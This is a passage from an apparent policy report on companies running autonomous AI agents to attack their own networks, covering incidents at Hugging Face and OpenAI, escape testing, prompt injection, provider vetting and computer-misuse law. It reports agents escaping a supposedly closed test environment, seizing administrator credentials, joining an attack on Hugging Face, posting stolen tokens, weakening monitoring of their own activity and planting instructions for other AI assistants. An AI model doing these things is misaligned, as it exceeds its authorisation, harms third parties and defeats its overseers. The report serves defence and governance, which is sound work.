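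Hugging Face avoided a worse kind of disruption. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical post-mortem, as saying that the agent made every potentially destructive request to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. Even so, according to SANS, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because responders couldn't distinguish scattered benchmark code from real malware.

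A company shouldn't rely on an agent's caution. It can limit how many requests the agent sends, deny it permission to delete anything, and name a person who may shut it down without asking first. Limited permissions contained one agent at Hugging Face. It obtained a machine's temporary credentials, but they covered only that machine, and the agent's attempts to see more of the system failed. Other agents found more powerful credentials that the company had not limited in this way.

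### False findings

False-positive rates in the trials and deployments varied from under 1% to 45%, but these rates don't measure how long people need to recognise a false report. METR's investigators had AI agents analyse transcripts that were too long for people to read. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important points. One agent missed a lot of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to notice these errors and expect that others remain.

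The usual safeguard is to have the agent reproduce a weakness before a person sees it. Judging by OpenAI's results, this seems to work for flaws in code. It is harder to apply to a claim such as "this account looks unused", which the agent can't prove by running a test.

Human review can also fail by rejecting true reports. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss, which should catch more real problems but will also mean more time spent on false ones.

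### Text that misdirects the agent

An agent reads whatever it finds on the systems it tests, including text that an outsider may have written. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in such text, hoping that an AI system will follow them. For example, a file might contain a note claiming that the owner has extended the test to another company's server. A human tester would probably phone someone to check, but an agent might accept the note.

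In AISI's test, Mythos 5 tried this on other AI systems by planting instructions for automated programming assistants to read. AISI doesn't report that any assistant followed them.

The message board is stronger evidence that agents can follow the wrong instructions. Of the 533 agents METR looked at that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% quickly joined the attack. Their assignments came from other agents that had no authority to give them, and METR thinks they may have treated these as instructions. The case differs from ordinary prompt injection because the agents shared a goal and were not trying to harm one another. A planted note might also turn a company's defensive agent against it. This failure is expected, but these incidents don't demonstrate it.

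OpenAI plans to train its models to resist messages from unverified sources, but has not reported how well this works. In the meantime, a company can limit the damage by keeping the list of permitted targets outside the agent's control and using separate software to block connections to any system that isn't on it. A false note could still waste the agent's time, but the agent couldn't connect to a system outside the list.

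Misleading material can also help defenders. SANS recommends planting fake accounts and systems because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. The company's own agent may mistake them for real ones too, so someone has to recognise the decoys in its findings.

### Stolen credentials and lists of weaknesses

On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store. They used it to create a new administrator credential, according to OpenAI and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). No outsider was involved, but an intruder who found the same material might have been able to do the same, so a test can create a weakness that remains after the test ends.

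Agents had also posted 14 working Hugging Face tokens to their message board, where any other agent could use them. They stored some of the data they took from Hugging Face in public places. A defensive agent that saved its results this way would give outsiders information they could use to attack its owner's network.

Theft of a defensive agent's list of weaknesses is so far only a predicted failure. An intruder who steals a list like Cloudflare's 7,245 findings doesn't need to search for flaws or test which ones are real. The list loses value as the company repairs the flaws, so a long backlog of repairs also increases this risk.

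The published safeguards, such as the login proxy in OpenAI's Defense Factory, keep secrets away from the agent. Anthropic tells testers to store the keys for its models outside the test environment. After the July outage, OpenAI stopped giving new research tasks the shared credential that agents had used to gain administrator access. This and other repairs closed that route, but agents found a different way to reach the internet two days after the rebuilt store came online.

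### When the agent finds nothing

Failed attacks can give false assurance, as OpenAI's logs illustrate. On 6 July, shortly after the repairs, agents tried three times to reach the internet through the rebuilt package store, and failed each time. Anyone who had treated those attempts as a test would have concluded that the repair worked, but an agent got through early on 8 July.

Three failures are weak evidence even if the attempts are independent. If an agent escapes in one run out of every 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 test runs will include no escapes. Testers need about 3,000 runs without an escape to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one in 1,000. Anthropic advises testers to have the model try to escape many times, under close supervision, before they begin a large evaluation. This is sensible, but it can't reveal a method that only a later model would discover.

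Copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, so a company may learn more from 10 runs with different models than from 100 with the same one. The company should also check that each run worked properly, since an agent with an expired password will find no route to payroll even if one exists.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. So if a company's agent reports no problems and its detection system raises no alarms, the company may be secure, or both may have missed something.

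### Intruders mistaken for the test

When a monitoring tool reported unusual scanning at OpenAI on 27 June, the staff on call correctly traced it to an ExploitGym test. They advised that there was no need to stop, but they had not established whether the activity was harmless. The agents had gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June, and they kept it until 5 July.

When a company's own agent attacks its network every day, staff could mistake an outside intruder for the agent. If the agent sets off 50 alarms a week and an intruder sets off one, staff who blame every alarm on the agent will be right 98% of the time and miss the only real intrusion. This hasn't happened in any of the disclosed incidents, though OpenAI came close when it treated a real compromise as part of a test.

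A company can guard against this by matching each alarm to a log of the agent's actions and investigating any alarm without a match. Some agents have weakened monitoring of their own activity, so the company needs records that the agent can't alter, such as those from the network it uses.

Being able to stop every agent at once also helps, because any activity that continues may come from an intruder or from a program that an agent left behind. OpenAI is building tools to do this. AISI stopped all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert on 28 July. But the agents' misconduct had begun three days earlier, and general network monitoring detected it only afterwards. AISI is now adding monitoring designed to flag or block an agent's actions as they happen.

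### When the models refused to help

Hugging Face's responders tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. To explain the attack, a model had to read the attacker's commands and malicious code, but the providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish responders from attackers.

The responders switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own machines, so the logs, which contained stolen credentials, never left the company. Hugging Face estimates that AI analysis let them do in hours what would usually take days, but it didn't time a team working without AI.

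Even METR's investigators, working on OpenAI's premises with its permission, at first ran into its cyber filters. OpenAI then gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters, and they describe this access as crucial to their work.

Providers can offer such exceptions through programmes for trusted defenders, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the attack. But an exception that arrives several days into an incident may be too late. SANS and Hugging Face both advise organisations to choose and test a capable open-weight model before they need it. Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that this can work, at least for a company whose business is hosting AI models. A hospital would have to find the hardware and someone who knows how to run the model.

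Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safety filters. Removing them for everyone would also help attackers, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running without these filters.

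## Who may run such agents and under what rules

An authorised tester and a criminal may send the same commands to the same server. Under American and British law, the main difference between them is permission from someone entitled to give it.

### Whose permission counts

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use at work. The court held that this wasn't a crime under the Act, because a person exceeds their access only by entering parts of a system that are closed to them, and misusing the open parts doesn't count. For a tester, the list of permitted systems and accounts therefore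 matters more under this law than the test's stated purpose.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to try to access programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is authorised only if the person is entitled to control it or has the consent of someone who is. A separate offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, whether the harm is intentional or reckless.

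A company can consent only to attacks on what it controls. Suppose the furniture retailer's agent finds a password for the booking system of the haulage firm that delivers its sofas. The retailer may use that system to book deliveries, but only the haulage firm can authorize an attack on it. If the retailer rents servers from a cloud host, it controls the programs it runs there, but not the host's hardware or the software that separates customers' data. Large hosts publish rules on which tests their customers may run.

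The retailer also can't authorise an agent to try its customers' passwords on their email accounts, even though it can authorise the agent to break into its customer database. Data-protection law still restricts what the retailer does with the records.

### When the agent chooses the next step

A manager can read a script before approving it and see every action it will take, but nobody can do this with an agent that chooses its own next step, as the agents in AISI's July test did when they acted against real people. The manager has to approve limits on what the agent may do rather than a list of actions, and something has to enforce those limits while the agent works.

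Security engineers normally give a program only the access its task requires, a principle called least privilege. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply this principle when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, and how to tie an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. NIST invited answers until April, and the draft set no rules. In October NIST was still publishing design principles, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

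An attacking agent makes the question harder, because its job is to gain access that nobody gave it. A company can handle this by setting separate rules for what the agent may find and what it may use. The retailer's agent could report that it had found the haulage firm's password, without using it to log in, and a person could then ask the firm for permission.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends checking an agent's permissions at every request and warns against checking them only when the agent starts. If the retailer removes a server from the scope at noon, an agent whose permissions were last checked at nine may still attack it at one.

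### Controls in the official guidance

British, American, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, including CISA and the UK's NCSC, published the joint guidance in May 2026. The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which agents had exceeded their instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency told organisations not to rely only on the safeguards inside a model, and to block an agent's network connections by default where possible.

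Both documents are about AI agents in general. The joint guidance explains how to red-team an agent, but it doesn't cover using one to red-team a network, and several of its controls are awkward for that purpose.

| Control | Official advice | Difficulty with an attacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | Clear objectives, explicit prohibitions and limits the agent can't override | A route into a supplier's system may appear only during the test |
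| Credentials | The minimum for the task, expiring when it ends | The agent is looking for other people's credentials |
| Identity | A separate identity for each agent | Security staff who recognise it know that the attack is a test |
| Logs | Detailed records that the agent can't alter | An intruder who reads them learns the company's weaknesses |
| Means to stop | An immediate halt, including cutting the agent's network access | Programs it left on other machines may keep running |
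| Human approval | Prior approval for actions with a high impact | Waiting makes the simulated attack slower than a real one |

A fairly simple solution to the identity problem is for a few managers to keep the register of agents and hide it from the staff who answer alarms. If something goes wrong, the managers can stop the exercise or tell the staff about it.

Approval is harder to arrange. If an agent takes 300 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, reviewing an hour of the agent's work takes two and a half hours. The person would soon start approving everything. The agencies instead want people to approve actions where a mistake would do serious damage, such as resetting a system, deleting important records or sending data out of the network. They also want the operator to decide in advance which actions need approval, because an agent left to decide could judge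 its next step harmless.

The NCSC wants organisations to assign responsibility to people before connecting an agent to real systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, organisations should decide who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Under the same advice, as reprinted by New Business, people are accountable for the consequences even when the system took the action.

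### Low-risk tasks and larger steps

OpenAI and the official agencies agree that an organisation should start small and give agents more freedom as it learns how they behave, but they differ on where this should lead. The joint guidance advises organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency, and recommends agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Trying to steal administrator passwords on a live network hardly fits that description. Testing in an isolated copy of the network comes closer, provided the copy contains no real customer data.

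Official advice has since become somewhat friendlier to defensive agents. In a July statement on the Hugging Face intrusion, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders", but that organisations should increase autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards mature. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* gives advice on using AI to search one's own code for flaws, and recommends limiting what the AI can do and access so that it doesn't leak information or disrupt systems. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that the government is also exploring using frontier models in its own defence.

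Another useful rule is to expand agents' workload and their permissions separately, as OpenAI does. For example, OpenAI reports that when its agents assign security issues to teams, 90.6% of the assignments are accepted. The remaining tenth do little harm, since a team that receives someone else's issue can pass it on. The same error rate would be intolerable for changes to live systems, which people at OpenAI still review. Other companies could likewise give agents more freedom first where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse.

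None of this guidance is binding, and it sets no minimum number of successful runs before the next step. OpenAI hasn't published such a threshold either.

### Who gets the strongest models

A company that wants to run an attacking agent also needs a model that will carry out attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic block many hacking requests in their public models and relax the blocks for customers they have vetted.

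OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher levels for people who prove that they work in defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* reports that OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* calls the programme the "governance model" for Daybreak.

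That page describes three levels of access from the GPT-5.5 period. The ordinary model had standard safeguards. Verified defenders got a version that refused less often, for work such as reviewing code and checking patches. Penetration testing and red teaming could require a third model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which came with stronger checks and needed separate approval that customers couldn't simply buy. Attacking agents like those Fabian proposes would mostly have needed this third level.

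Besides Project Glasswing, which is for selected organisations, Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program that checks individual security professionals.

The case for vetting is that a request alone doesn't show whether the person making it owns the target. An identity check gives the provider more evidence, and someone who has shown a passport has more to lose from misuse. The provider can also cut off a member who attacks other people's systems. OpenAI doesn't expect the checks to stop all misuse, but thinks they reduce the risk enough to let it offer stronger capabilities to more defenders.

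Vetting also turns away honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 100 are criminals and the rest are defenders. A check that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly rejects 5% of the defenders would keep out 90 criminals and 495 defenders. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm a criminal could do with the model and what the rejected defenders can use instead.

Independent researchers are probably rejected more often than defenders at large companies. A bank can supply company records and a contact at OpenAI, while a freelance researcher may have neither. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists Bank of America, Citi and Cisco among the participants. In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher complains that OpenAI refused their individual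 application even though the identity check had succeeded. Support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. Anthropic's programme had accepted the same person immediately.

The researcher suspects a software fault, and one complaint isn't enough to tell how often OpenAI turns away legitimate applicants. But the complaint points to a weakness in the process, because a mistaken refusal matters much more when nobody can correct it.

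Small organisations without security staff, such as some clinics, usually depend on an outside firm. OpenAI's rules let an approved firm test a clinic's systems with the clinic's explicit permission, but only the firm's own approved staff may use the model. The firm can't build the model into a service that the clinic runs for itself. This stops approved firms from reselling access to strangers, but it also means the clinic gets help only when the firm has staff to spare.

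Vetting becomes less effective as open-weight models improve. Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls "fall apart" once models are widely available, and that even restricted models can leak. This is a good reason not to rely on vetting for long, but vetting still has some use while open-weight models lag behind. Slow approval, though, gives small organisations less time to benefit from the defender's window.

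### An audited range or one's own network

Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build powerful offensive agents but confine them to audited cyber ranges. Only defensive agents, trained on what the offensive ones discover, would leave the range.

In the retailer's case, offensive agents in a range might discover that old reporting accounts often have more rights than they need. A defensive agent could then look for such accounts at the retailer and suggest removing the extra rights, without trying to change a customer's address. A mistake by this agent would probably do less damage, and an intruder who stole it would get a less dangerous tool. Attackers copied ARTEX, a testing tool, and used it against banks, which supports the worry about theft.

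The proposal gives up much of what Google and OpenAI want from self-attack. A shared range would miss the same flaws as an isolated copy, and probably more, because it isn't built to match any one company's network. A defensive agent might suspect that the retailer's test network can reach payroll, but someone would still have to try the route to be sure.

The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. OpenAI does most of its testing in isolated copies, which resemble private ranges without an outside auditor. The two sides disagree most over Fabian's red-team agent, which would need to work on the live network. A company could combine the approaches by letting an agent explore freely in an audited copy and allowing it only a few approved actions on the live system.

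A rule confining these agents to a range would also require checks that the range is closed. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be closed, so an auditor would have to test the confinement repeatedly as well as review its design. The rule would bind only defenders who accept it. Attackers already use agents on live networks, and a defensive agent trained in a range on last year's discoveries may miss what attackers do next.

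It also isn't clear that developers can remove a model's ability to attack while keeping its ability to recognise an attack. Understanding why a combination of permissions is dangerous requires a good deal of knowledge about how to exploit it. Moonshot's attempt to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking removed only a small part of the model's skill, which suggests that separating the two abilities would be difficult.

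### Three days to patch

The most detailed new rules are about repairing flaws. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued BOD 26-04, a directive that binds US federal civilian agencies. It sorts flaws by whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate every step of the exploit, and whether the exploit gives partial or total control.

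If a flaw is in the worst category on all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether an intruder got in before the fix. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait for the next major upgrade, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains. Agencies must meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026. The directive applies to contractors only through their contracts.

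CISA hopes agencies can fix a few flaws faster by postponing many others. At one large agency it studied, 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

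The law firm Wiley Rein is also sceptical. Its alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch. The guidance also doesn't cover flaws that attackers are using before CISA lists them. This second gap may be large, because many of the attacked flaws in VulnCheck's canary data were missing from CISA's list.

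As AI improves, attackers will probably be able to automate more exploits, which would move more flaws into the urgent classes. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, now requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the provider has evidence to the contrary (FedRAMP 2026). It moved its new rules forward by about six months, to 7 December, and will revoke the certification of providers that don't follow them after 7 March 2027.

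An attacking agent could supply some of the evidence. If it exploits a flaw without help, the provider knows that the attack can be automated, but the provider learns much less from a failure, because a stronger agent might succeed.

Neither the directive's published key actions nor FedRAMP's notice sets rules for using AI agents as testers. CISA (2026) mentions AI as a reason defenders may have less time between a patch and an attack. The duty to look for intruders still affects companies and agencies that run such agents. CISA's guidance allows 72 hours for the investigation, and investigators could waste much of that time on traces left by the organisation's own agent unless they have its logs.

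### Europe's tests of banks

The European Union goes further and requires some firms to let testers attack them. DORA requires critical financial firms to undergo threat-led tests, which must cover live systems that support critical functions. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the staff who defend the network don't. A public authority oversees the process.

DORA's rules are written for human testers. External testers need a good reputation, technical expertise and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. Detailed rules from 2025 require a red-team manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. They also require the active attack to last at least twelve weeks.

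These provisions don't mention autonomous agents or forbid a qualified team from using one. A bank could probably let its testers use an agent for part of the exercise, but a nightly run by an agent alone wouldn't meet the requirements. The bank must also control the risks to its data and services, so it would have to explain to the authority how it would keep the agent within the scope of the test.

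DORA partly solves the problem of suppliers. If a bank's critical functions depend on a technology provider, the bank can include the provider in the test, but it must arrange the provider's participation and stays responsible for complying with the rules. Both organisations have then authorised the test. An ordinary company would have to negotiate its supplier's permission itself.

### Who pays when an agent goes too far

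Suppose the retailer's agent exceeds its scope, logs in to the haulage firm's booking system and accidentally deletes a week of deliveries. Neither the American nor the British computer misuse law lets a prosecutor charge the agent. The prosecutor would have to show what a person at the retailer intended or knew.

That may be difficult if the managers had clearly excluded the booking system and had no reason to expect the agent to enter it. It becomes easier if the agent had done the same thing the week before and they had restarted it without changes. A manager who deliberately sent the agent into the system couldn't escape responsibility because software issued the commands.

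The haulage firm could also sue the retailer for its losses. To succeed in negligence, it would have to prove that the retailer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused a loss that the law allows it to recover. It wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to break in. A court might well use the published guidance to decide what was reasonable. Even though the guidance is voluntary, a retailer that had given the agent a permanent administrator password and had no way to stop it would have a weak defence.

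The model's maker could also be sued, and OpenAI tries to pass some of that risk to the customer by contract. Members of Trusted Access are responsible for everything that happens under their credentials. If someone uses those credentials in breach of the programme's terms, the member must cover what OpenAI has to pay third parties, and the usual limits on the member's liability don't apply. Government bodies are exempt where the law forbids them to accept such a clause.

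The terms prohibit attacks on live systems without authorisation, so OpenAI could argue that the retailer breached them when the deliveries were deleted. The retailer could reply that it gave the right instructions and the model didn't follow them. The contract doesn't clearly settle that dispute. It also binds only OpenAI and the retailer, so it can't stop the haulage firm from suing either of them.

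The haulage firm has to find out whose agent it was before it can sue anyone. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They include shutting down the unwanted activity, coordinating with the affected parties and notifying the government. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed".

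The practices depend heavily on the operator, who may not notice that an agent has left its scope or may prefer not to report it. They also define a control incident in a way that excludes actions an outside attacker directed. If a criminal had planted a note that sent the retailer's agent into the booking system, the definition would not have covered the incident, even though the haulage firm would have lost the same deliveries.
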